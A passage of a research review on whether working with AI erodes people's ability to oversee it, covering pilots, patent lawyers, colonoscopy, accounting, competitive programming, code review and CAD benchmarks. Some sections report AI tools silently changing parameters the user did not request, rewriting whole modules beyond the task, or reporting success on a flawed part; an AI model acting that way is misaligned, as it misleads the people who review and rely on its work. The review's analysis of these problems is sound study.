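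Physical skills can erode too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Casner and colleagues' more reassuring result may partly reflect what they counted as an error, since a pilot can become noticeably less precise without straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

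Long experience therefore does not fully protect a skill that someone has stopped using. However, the strongest evidence for this concerns total disuse and precise hand flying, neither of which is much like reviewing a CAD model.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the patent would protect. A lawyer can write a claim that reads well but protects the wrong thing. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lawyers who draft with AI get better or worse at this work.

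The experiment enrolled 133 lawyers at 11 US firms that draft patents for Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports that two-thirds, chosen at random, received an AI drafting assistant built by Google, while the rest went without it until the study ended. After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' materials. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that lawyers with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 higher the second.

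At 90 days, everyone also had to redline a patent application, which means reviewing it and marking corrections, without AI. This is closer to oversight than most unaided tests because the lawyer has to find and fix weaknesses in an existing draft. The researchers' preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to score the work from 1 to 5 on legal strength, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and strategic ambiguity. These scores rate the quality of the work, so they don't show what share of the weaknesses the lawyers found.

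*Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal, reports that lawyers who had worked with AI scored an average of 0.32 standard deviations higher on this test than those who had not. Among senior lawyers, those with at least seven years in practice, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the seniors who had used AI would outscore the average senior who had not.

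Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, written by two of the researchers, reports that more juniors scored high and more scored low. Yet while using the AI, juniors had improved their drafts more than seniors had. Autor described the tool to Lichtenberg as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

The researchers suggest that lawyers may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn lasting skills from working with AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, their interpretation is that AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This fits the school and programming experiments, in which learners sometimes produced better work but learned less. However, nobody assigned the juniors to a particular way of using the assistant, so the experiment does not show what caused the difference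 between them.

The result for juniors also comes from very few people. Only 24 took the unaided test, 17 from the group with AI and seven from the group without it, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. By the standard formula, groups of that size give a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. Juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much, without the experiment detecting it. Seven scores are also too few to show how widely juniors' results normally vary. The finding that AI helps seniors' judgement and not juniors' is therefore much less certain than the finding that it improved their drafts.

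*Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, describes an experiment in which law students used AI to pull together legal materials. The researchers had feared that these students would struggle to apply the rules later without AI, but they did better. As with the undergraduates who learned about gene editing, AI may have helped by taking over work the test didn't require.

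### How far the lawyers' result goes

The patent experiment counts against the idea that AI quickly erodes experienced people's ability to review. Senior lawyers who used AI for three months outperformed colleagues who had worked without it. But three months is short for people with seven or more years of practice, whereas Casner's pilots had spent most of their careers with automation. The lawyers' skills could still fade over several years, especially if they delegate more as the tools improve.

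Under the registered plan, lawyers in the AI group would also first be trained to use AI well for patent drafting, and the assistant was meant to critique claims as well as draft them. Either the training or the critiques could have taught senior lawyers something about reviewing. A CAD assistant that adds a hole and reports success would teach designers less than one that criticises their work.

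Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study, which was planned for up to 350. If lawyers who were struggling with the assistant were more likely to leave, the AI group would look better than it should. Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven researchers, though its representatives described the work as Autor's independent research. Outside graders scored the work without knowing who had AI, which reduces the room for bias in scoring but not the effect of dropouts.

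These results come from lawyers who used a drafting assistant but still worked on the text themselves. An agent that completes whole applications might give lawyers less practice. In medicine, where AI marks suspicious areas during an examination, doctors' unaided detection fell after they began using it.

### Which CAD and DevOps skills might fade

What the pilots and lawyers suggest about CAD, PLM and DevOps users is only inference.

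Tuning a beacon resembles knowing a software tool's commands, and the pilots could still do it when they needed to. An experienced designer who delegates for some years might also remember how to open a sketch or change a dimension, and forgotten commands are easy to look up. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of a process that a computer had been managing for them. For a designer, keeping track would mean knowing which features depend on which, and what else will move if the bracket gets wider. For a DevOps engineer, it would mean knowing which services are running, what has changed and what the next command will affect.

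Time pressure matters here, as it did in Bainbridge's argument. A designer who has lost track of a model can work out its dependencies again from its history, but a DevOps engineer facing a failing service may not have time to catch up.

The instrument failures suggest also testing whether designers investigate when something seems wrong. Five pilots noticed a problem with their altimeter but did not look at the working ones, which would have taken a moment. A designer would make a similar mistake with the bracket by sensing that something about the hole is odd but not trying another width. Designers might lose this habit of checking even if they could still explain why it matters.

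Strategic knowledge also includes principles, such as tying a hole's position to the edge that matters, and the pilot experiment provides little evidence about those. Its navigation errors were mostly failures to follow a plan printed on a chart. Patent review is a better comparison, because lawyers must judge whether a document does what the client needs. The lawyers' results suggest that experienced designers could work with AI for a few months without losing their judgement, provided they still read and correct what it makes. Designers who only approve finished parts would get less of that practice, and the lawyers' results don't show whether they would keep their judgement.

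## Field records from hospitals, offices and programming platforms

The patent experiment lasted three months, and the lawyers in it knew they were being studied. Records of ordinary work can cover longer periods and show what people do when no researcher is watching. But nobody randomly assigned the people in these records to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the results. The records below come from hospitals, an accounting firm, a programming platform, a call centre and a software company. None covers CAD or PLM, though the accountants relied on enterprise software that resembles PLM, and the software company's developers review changes much as DevOps engineers do.

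### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without this AI after they had become used to it.

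The researchers took records from four Polish centres that installed the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres belonged to a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, while doctors were getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

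| Period | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma or cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms made little difference.

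Doctors call this share the adenoma detection rate. It is not comparable to a reviewer's detection rate, because nobody knows how many of these patients had a growth that the doctor missed. The share can fall because doctors miss more growths or because fewer patients have them.

The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (8 in 648 examinations, compared with 6 in 795). If they did get worse, it was mainly at finding less dangerous growths, although these numbers are too small to rule out a change in how often they found serious ones.

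The fall was also uneven. In Budzyń and colleagues' results, the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance, while the five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4% and account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The centres that started with the highest shares also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

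### What else changed at the centres

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, halfway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. They were somewhat younger, which lowers the chance of finding one, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

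The results with the AI on are another reason to suspect that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which this kind of AI raised the share by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the share with AI should have been around 35%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would lower the later figures both with and without AI. Lost skill might do the same, but the AI should then have made up for much of the loss.

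Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same figures, that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in the comparison groups had also become used to it and searched less well when it was off. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had the AI off were chosen at random. The study lacks withdrawal times, which record how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and a doctor who hurries finds less regardless of skill. Zhou adds that the shares were low by American standards, where the target is 35%, so the result may not apply to hospitals that find more.

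The researchers later became more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". A commentary published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But in a later reply to readers' letters, the researchers described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and said that clinical studies must now determine whether the effect is genuine.

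### Lost skill or less searching

Even if the doctors did get worse, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They also kept practising it, working without AI in 648 of the 1,382 later examinations. The pilots who made mistakes when navigating by radio beacon had gone without practice for far longer. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone cannot explain their result, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over such a short period, but the same reasoning also counts against deskilling.

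Their own explanation is that people who rely on an AI disengage, becoming less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022), which found that people watching colonoscopy video moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in one of the letters, infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. However, Troya and colleagues measured eye movements while the AI was on, so their study doesn't show that the habit persists when the AI is off.

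Such a habit would be easier to reverse than lost skill. If the doctors had only stopped searching as hard, a reminder or a few days without the AI might restore their results. Budzyń and colleagues did not report whether the doctors found more when the AI was off for more days in a row, and they had too few examinations per doctor to track individuals reliably.

In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on bringing every fold of the bowel into view. A designer whose software flags missing holes might likewise spend more time on what each dimension depends on. Van de Sande and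 colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well the doctors did the other parts of the examination, so their study can't show that any shift in effort was useful.

Colonoscopy is also only a partial guide to CAD, because the doctor searches a moving image in real time, while a designer can reopen a model and check it again the next day. The habit of looking only where the software points could carry over. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' study did something similar when they commented mostly on lines near those that ChatGPT had marked.

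All 19 Polish doctors had finished their training, so the study did not test for never-skilling. Some evidence about learners comes from other hospital settings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites Sundaresan and Güler (2025), who found that emergency department staff improved more slowly with experience after their hospital adopted a tool that recommends decisions. It also describes Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which the senior surgeon could control the whole operation from a console. Trainees therefore had less to do and the approved way of learning stopped working, though some found other ways to practise. The robot took away work that trainees had learned from, although it did not make decisions as an AI does.

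### Accountants who lost their software

The best case for studying long-term effects is an accounting firm in northern Europe that has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) interviewed its staff for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. Part of the firm's work is tracking how a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. The client's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts for this loss, and the accountant has to track the gap. If nobody adjusts for it, the gap can grow for years and become hard to trace to its source.

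In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did this automatically. The accountants entered each item's price and the method for writing it off. The program calculated the loss in value, filled in a form just like the tax office's, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. As far as the accountants could tell, it did everything correctly.

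The accountants remained legally responsible for the figures but gradually stopped examining them. One remembered copying the program's suggested text straight into replies to the tax office. Another often stopped listening in training sessions because the program already applied the rules. The program could provide explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely requested them.

In 2015 managers replaced the firm's accounting programs with a single standard system that could not do this work. They had not realised how much the accountants depended on the old program. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the one colleague whose job was to keep up with the rules soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The old program had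 always done this, and one accountant said the team "kind of didn't even know" that they should. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the differences and correct the tax reports.

This mistake was harder to notice than the bracket's fixed 90. A reviewer who opens the hole's sketch can see that number and question it, but the accountants had left out a whole step, which gave a reviewer nothing to question. An overseer who doesn't know that a step exists can't ask an AI to do it or notice that the AI has skipped it.

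### From not checking to not knowing

The case includes all three ways an overseer can fail. One accountant, who had worked there since before the firm adopted the program, no longer felt sure how to do the task (deskilling). Two others, who had joined the department around the time the program was introduced, never learned the finer points (never-skilling). All of them had stopped checking the program's output carefully (disengagement).

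Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the disengagement came first and caused the rest. In their account, the program's success made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it did and to rule changes. Their skill then faded, which made the task harder to do by hand and the program more attractive. Managers became complacent too. They had arranged outside training for one person, but only encouraged the others to go and never tested what they knew.

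If this is right, the distinction between disengagement and deskilling may matter less over several years than over three months. The Polish doctors may only have been searching less carefully in early 2022. If they went on doing so for seven years, they could lose the skill itself, as the accountants did. No one has published a long-term follow-up of the doctors.

The accountants regained their skills. They studied old client files, extracted calculations from the discontinued program to work out its logic, and read the tax rules. The firm ran workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They could also ask others for help, including the head of their unit, who knew the task well. A firm whose last experts had retired would have found it harder to recover.

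### How far the accounting case applies to PLM

Product lifecycle management (PLM) software raises similar difficulties because its users track relations among thousands of records over many years. Suppose that whenever a company replaces a bolt, an agent sets the date the change takes effect and updates every assembly that uses the bolt. The staff might approve such changes for years. If the company then moved to a PLM system without that agent, they might not know that someone has to check the assemblies one by one.

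However, the accountants' errors appeared only after the firm had removed the program. For seven years it had saved them a great deal of time without any visible harm. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and says that complacency caught his team off guard. The case is strong evidence that people come to depend on a tool, but weaker evidence that they miss its mistakes, because this one apparently made very few. The accountants would probably have missed an error, since they were sending the program's reports to the tax office unexamined. An AI that makes occasional mistakes would do more harm to people who don't check its work, but it might also give them more reason to keep checking.

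Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom had done the affected work. They relied on these people's memories and did not test their skills. They found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally. They would have had no reason to write about a firm that removed similar software without trouble, so the case cannot show how often the problem occurs.

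*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, cites contrary evidence from Sayed, who found that enterprise resource planning systems did not deskill the employees who used them. These systems manage a company's purchasing, stock and accounts, and are closely related to PLM. The report also cites Orellana, who found that employees came to know less about the task but more about the software. That may be a fair exchange as long as people operate the software themselves, but with a natural-language layer they could lose their knowledge of the software as well.

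### Practice records on Codeforces

Interviews at one firm cannot show how common such losses are. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users practise on programming problems and enter timed contests that determine their skill rating. They can have an AI solve the practice problems. Yao also identified users who had reached either of two international finals, one for university students and one for school students, where contestants compete under supervision without AI.

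Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs of it. A programmer working alone typically submits a solution that fails, finds the bug and tries again within minutes. Someone who submits an AI's solution is more likely to pass the first time, but if it fails, they may be unable to fix code they didn't write. Yao combined three measures into one score, which he calls the "AI-prompt signature": more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure. A high score also means less practice at debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

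Among 5,283 users who had not reached the finals, those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained an average of 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. The link was strongest among users who entered their first rated contest after mid-2021, when AI coding tools were becoming available, and close to zero among those who started before 2019. Among 1,407 users who had reached the finals at some point, Yao found no clear link. The slower growth he describes among non-finalists is a form of never-skilling, since they were still improving.

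At the university finals, the pattern seemed to reverse. Among contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted most towards the signature were on teams that solved more problems without AI. The effect was small, since a shift one standard deviation larger went with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with contestants who had started before 2019, and the average team solved about five. The result also rests on only 67 AI-era contestants, and the trend among them alone could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

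Yao explains this by distinguishing two ways people use AI for practice. Some have it solve the problems for them, while others use it for hints and explanations but still do the work. Both kinds of practice leave a similar record. Contests without AI then eliminate those who haven't learned to solve problems alone, so those who remain are mostly people who used AI well.

### Why the Codeforces records do not show cause

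This explanation fits the results, but Yao does not claim to have shown that AI caused them, and he is not certain that the signature measures AI use. Established users didn't change their habits when ChatGPT came out. Users who started between 2019 and mid-2021 practised much like those who started later, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The increase in first-time successes was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where an AI would be most likely to supply a correct answer. A gradual change in how people practise, unrelated to AI, could produce the same records.

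The users also chose for themselves how to practise. Someone who had lost interest in the contests might hand more problems to an AI and improve more slowly, without the first causing the second. Codeforces holds its contests online without supervision, so some users may have had AI help there too, which would raise their ratings and hide part of any loss of skill.

The contrast between ordinary users and finalists is fragile as well. Yao's main analysis covers only people who kept practising after ChatGPT's release, which excludes 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others. When he relaxed this requirement as far as he could, finalists with a stronger signature also improved more slowly. The two results also use different measures, the strength of the signature for ordinary users and the change in it for finalists. Among ordinary users, Yao found no link between that change and their ratings.

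The records do suggest, as the Turkish school trial did, that a person's practice results say little about what they can do alone.

### Speed during outages and practice against chess computers

In some field records, people also kept or gained skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre that gave its workers a generative AI assistant. The assistant's occasional outages provided a natural test of how workers performed without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that workers who had used the AI still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it.

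This is good evidence against the idea that working with AI always leaves people less capable without it. The workers were doing their normal jobs and had no chance to prepare for an outage. They still had to conduct each chat themselves, so they may have learned from the assistant as they went. In this they were more like the patent lawyers, who continued to work on the text, than the accountants, whose program produced a finished report. But speed is only part of the job, and it is a poor measure of oversight because a worker can answer quickly without noticing that the answer is wrong.

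Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Weaker players gained most, and those at world-championship level did not improve. The computer replaced only the opponent, so players still chose every move of their own, whereas a natural-language layer usually chooses the steps in the software for the user.

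### A company that doubled its output

The accounting program rarely made mistakes and the call-centre study measured speed, so neither shows whether more errors get through when people delegate most of their work to AI agents. That requires records of what happened to the work afterwards. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) obtained such records for 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

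The company met its target after ten months. By then its developers were using recent coding agents, and it labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written. He and colleagues estimate that AI made each developer about one and a half times as productive by this measure, but they cannot tell how much of the remaining increase was also due to AI.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
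| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen if the developers had been letting many more errors through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also the best evidence here that a company can hand most of its coding to agents for several months without obvious damage.

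A stable share still means more reverted changes when the total grows. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, although the number of pull requests rose faster. More importantly, developers revert a change only when someone notices that it is wrong. If reviewers become worse at noticing problems, errors can remain in the code while the revert rate stays low. The revert rate would also not capture the software equivalent of the bracket's fixed 90. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

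The records on review are less reassuring. Pull requests tripled across the company, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but some of these reviewers probably had less time to read.

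He and colleagues did not test the reviewers' skills, so their findings do not show that the reviewers had lost any. The reviewers also do not seem to have been careless about AI-written code in particular. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments. The main problem was the volume of work. Reviewers could face this problem without having lost any skill, and retraining them would not fix it. Over several years, however, people who mostly approve changes without comment might lose skill as the accountants did.

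Public software projects show a similar tendency, at least where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical figure for AI-written changes was 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For the most heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the reviewed share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

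## What is known about CAD and PLM

The CAD studies below measure how often AI models build the right part, how people work with AI tools, and what experienced CAD users know. They suggest which errors an overseer would have to catch and which knowledge the AI is likely to displace. None of them tests whether people lose skill when an AI operates the software for them, and none covers PLM.

### How often AI models build the right part

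*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 600 parts, using written descriptions that give every dimension. The seven general-purpose models wrote each part in CadQuery, which defines parts in Python code. If the code failed to run, the model received the error message and could try again up to three times.

The parts fall into four levels. Level 1 consists of basic shapes. Level 2 combines shapes by joining and cutting them, and adds features such as fillets on the cut edges. Level 3 needs advanced operations, such as a sweep, which drags an outline along a curved path, or a loft, which blends one outline into another. Level 4 has 100 objects that people might really ask for, from machine parts to medical devices, each made of a single solid piece.

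| Model | No valid part, levels 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Overlap with the correct part, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% / 20% / 68% / 61% | 0.59 / 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20% / 44% / 70% / 54% | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% / 22% / 69% / 55% | 0.54 / 0.42 / 0.17 |
| Text2CAD, a specialised model | 11% / 6% / 2% / not reported | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.04 |

Overlap is the volume that the AI's part and the correct part share, divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. It was calculated only for valid parts, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.23 at level 3 covers only the third of its parts that were valid. Wang and colleagues call the results on the first two levels reasonable, but few manufacturers would accept a part with an overlap of 0.59.

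The general-purpose models in this test date from around late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Later work also suggests that results depend heavily on the system around the model. In *ExpConCAD*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a different, vaguer set of descriptions, along the lines of "a flat plate with two circular through holes". When they asked GPT-5 directly for the part, it produced nothing valid 38.5% of the time. When they had it first work out the construction steps, fill in the missing spatial relations, and then write the code, with repairs if the code failed, the share of invalid results fell to 0.5%.

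In *ToolCAD*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to operate the CAD program FreeCAD step by step, as a natural-language layer does. Training raised its success rate on detailed, expert-level instructions from 28% to 62%, about the same as that of the much larger GPT-4o.

### Parts that build but are wrong

It takes no expertise to notice that a part failed to build. The specialised model in the table almost always produced something valid, but almost never the right shape. At level 4, Gemini 3 Flash failed to build only 17% of the objects, far fewer than any other model, but its scores for getting the features right were among the lowest.

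Similarly, in ExpConCAD, invalid parts almost disappeared, but the average overlap with the reference part rose only from 0.28 to 0.37. Part of the remaining gap is harmless, because a vague request has several acceptable answers. But as AI systems get better at producing valid parts, a larger share of their remaining errors will be errors that somebody has to look for.

These scores also miss the kind of error in the bracket example. A bracket with its hole fixed at 90 mm would have a perfect overlap of 1. At level 4, Wang and colleagues had another AI judge each object from eight pictures of its outside, which cannot show what a dimension depends on. ExpConCAD mostly fills in relations that make the shape valid. For a plate with two holes, it ensures the holes lie inside the plate, don't overlap, and go all the way through. It can't determine which edge a hole should follow if the plate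 gets wider, unless the user specifies it.

Training an AI to avoid invalid parts can create hidden errors. In *PR-CAD*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly by penalising it whenever its output failed to run. They noticed that it sometimes changed things the user had not asked it to change. In their example, a user asks for a ring whose outer radius is smaller than its inner radius, which is impossible. The model reduces the inner radius as well, and the ring builds without an error. *PR-CAD* presents this as robustness, and for a decorative ring it may be what the user wants. If the ring has to fit over a shaft, an error message would be better. A reviewer who checks only the dimension they asked about would miss the change.

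### Novices and experts with the same assistant

An and colleagues also had experts and novices make parts with PR-CAD. In one condition they had to get the part from a single request, and in the other they could look at the result and ask for changes.

| | Single request | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56% succeeded, in about 7 minutes | 100% succeeded, in about 11 minutes |
| Novices | 31% succeeded, in about 9 minutes | 81% succeeded, in about 24 minutes |

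The step-by-step times are the average number of requests multiplied by the average time for each.

An and colleagues emphasise that novices working step by step did better than experts limited to a single request (81% against 56%). This gap reflects the difference in working method more than the difference between the two groups. When the experts could also work step by step, all of them succeeded, and they took less than half as long as the novices.

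An and colleagues don't say how many people took part. The success rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each cell of the table may represent 16 attempts. If so, the novices succeeded 13 times and the experts 9 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even a much larger study of this kind would not measure unaided skill. Everybody had the AI in both conditions, so a novice who could not draw a rectangle in a CAD program might still have succeeded. Nobody modelled a part without the AI before or after the study, so we can't tell whether the novices learned anything or the experts forgot anything. The Turkish school trial showed that good results with an AI can accompany worse results without it.

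The study also didn't measure oversight. Its participants worked towards a shape they already had in mind, which is easier than finding a fault that doesn't change the shape. The result supports the narrower claim that working step by step lets people without CAD training get the simple parts they want. It also suggests that expertise remains useful when an AI does the modelling, although it's unclear from the study which part of the experts' knowledge made them faster.

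### Robot programmers with an agent

Professional engineers doing their own kind of work did less well. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) studied four people who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies, which builds automated production equipment. The engineers write code in a specialised language and watch the robot move in a 3D simulation, so their work is closer to CAD than most programming is. They had 7 to 14 years' experience with the simulation software.

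The engineers worked on six kinds of task on each of two days, eight weeks apart, using an agent for half of them. On the second day they switched which kinds they did with the agent, so everyone except one engineer, who missed that day, did every kind both ways. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. They did as well or better with the agent only when they had to write many similar movement routines.

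One task was to find and fix eight errors that the team's leader had planted in a program. Over the two days, the engineers fixed 27 of 32 errors without AI and 9 of 24 with the agent. Two engineers missed errors with the agent on the first day, then fixed all eight in a similar program without it on the second. Since these two still had the skill to find such errors, deskilling cannot explain why they missed some on the first day.

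The model was probably a large part of the problem. AKE's customers do not allow their code on cloud services, so the agent ran on the company's own server using GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights that is much weaker than the best current models. The agent also had no access to the simulation and could not see how the robot moved. The exact numbers mean little because so few people took part and the team leader who graded the solutions knew which ones involved AI.

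The engineers had the agent make every change, including ones they could have made faster themselves, such as adding or removing a comma. The agent then rewrote large parts of the program, sometimes whole modules, and moved away from versions that had been correct. The engineers handed over everything, whereas vendors expect people to hand over the tedious commands and keep the design decisions. If people do the same over months, they will lose practice in more than commands. But these engineers were new to the tool and had been told to use it, so they might become more selective with experience.

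Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. This is weak evidence because only four tasks were finished in total. Getting work out of an agent may also take different skills from noticing when the work is wrong.

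### What CAD users learn from years of practice

Whether delegation harms oversight depends on which knowledge people stop practising. Bhavnani and John found that CAD users can be fluent in commands without knowing how to use them well. One architectural user trimmed ceiling lines around 21 vents one at a time, even though he had used the command for selecting lines as a group in other tasks. Using it here would have cut his time by 71%, according to a model of the job's individual steps. Nine colleagues in the same office could have saved between 40% and 75% of their time with similar strategies.

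*From Sufficient to Efficient Usage* (Bhavnani and John, 1997) describes a CAD user who drew an L-shaped outline, made a mirror copy of it, and only then filled in the pattern that represents concrete, so he had to fill in both shapes by hand. If he had filled in the first shape before copying it, the copy would have included the pattern.

Experience may eventually teach some strategies. The same paper cites a spreadsheet study by Nilsen and colleagues in which one task was to give five columns one width and a sixth column another. The quick way is to set all six at once and then change the exception. After 16 months of use, 2 of 14 business students did this, compared with 6 of 7 experts with at least three years' experience. The experts may have learned it through longer practice, or people who like finding shortcuts may be more likely to become experts.

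Bhavnani and John suggest that users are slow to learn better strategies because poor ones leave no visible trace. An architect who draws by hand in the wrong order smudges the paper, but a CAD drawing prints cleanly however badly it was built. The weakness appears only when someone changes the drawing. For example, if a shape was drawn as four separate lines instead of a closed outline, a colleague who drags one side will pull it away from the rest.

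An AI layer clearly displaces knowledge of the software's commands. In Text2CAD-Bench, Wang and colleagues described every part both by its appearance and as a sequence of modelling steps. On the two easier levels, the models generally did better with the description of appearance, so knowing the steps was no advantage. GPT-5.2, for example, failed on 11% of basic shapes described by appearance and 20% of those described as steps. For advanced shapes the difference shrank, and several models came closer to the correct shape when they had the steps, so knowing how to construct a part may still help with difficult ones.

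The layer also makes many of the strategies that Bhavnani and John studied less important. Grouping lines before editing them saves a person many clicks, but how an AI handles 21 vents matters much less. An overseer could forget such shortcuts without much harm.

Other strategies matter for as long as people change the model. Bhavnani and John recommend making dependencies known to the computer, so that a change to one object carries over to the objects that depend on it. The bracket's designer needed to do this. The AI now makes the first decision about how to set up these dependencies, and the overseer still has to judge it. If an AI also makes the later edits and repairs whatever breaks without reporting it, designers may also stop learning about dependencies from failed edits, though none of these studies tested this.

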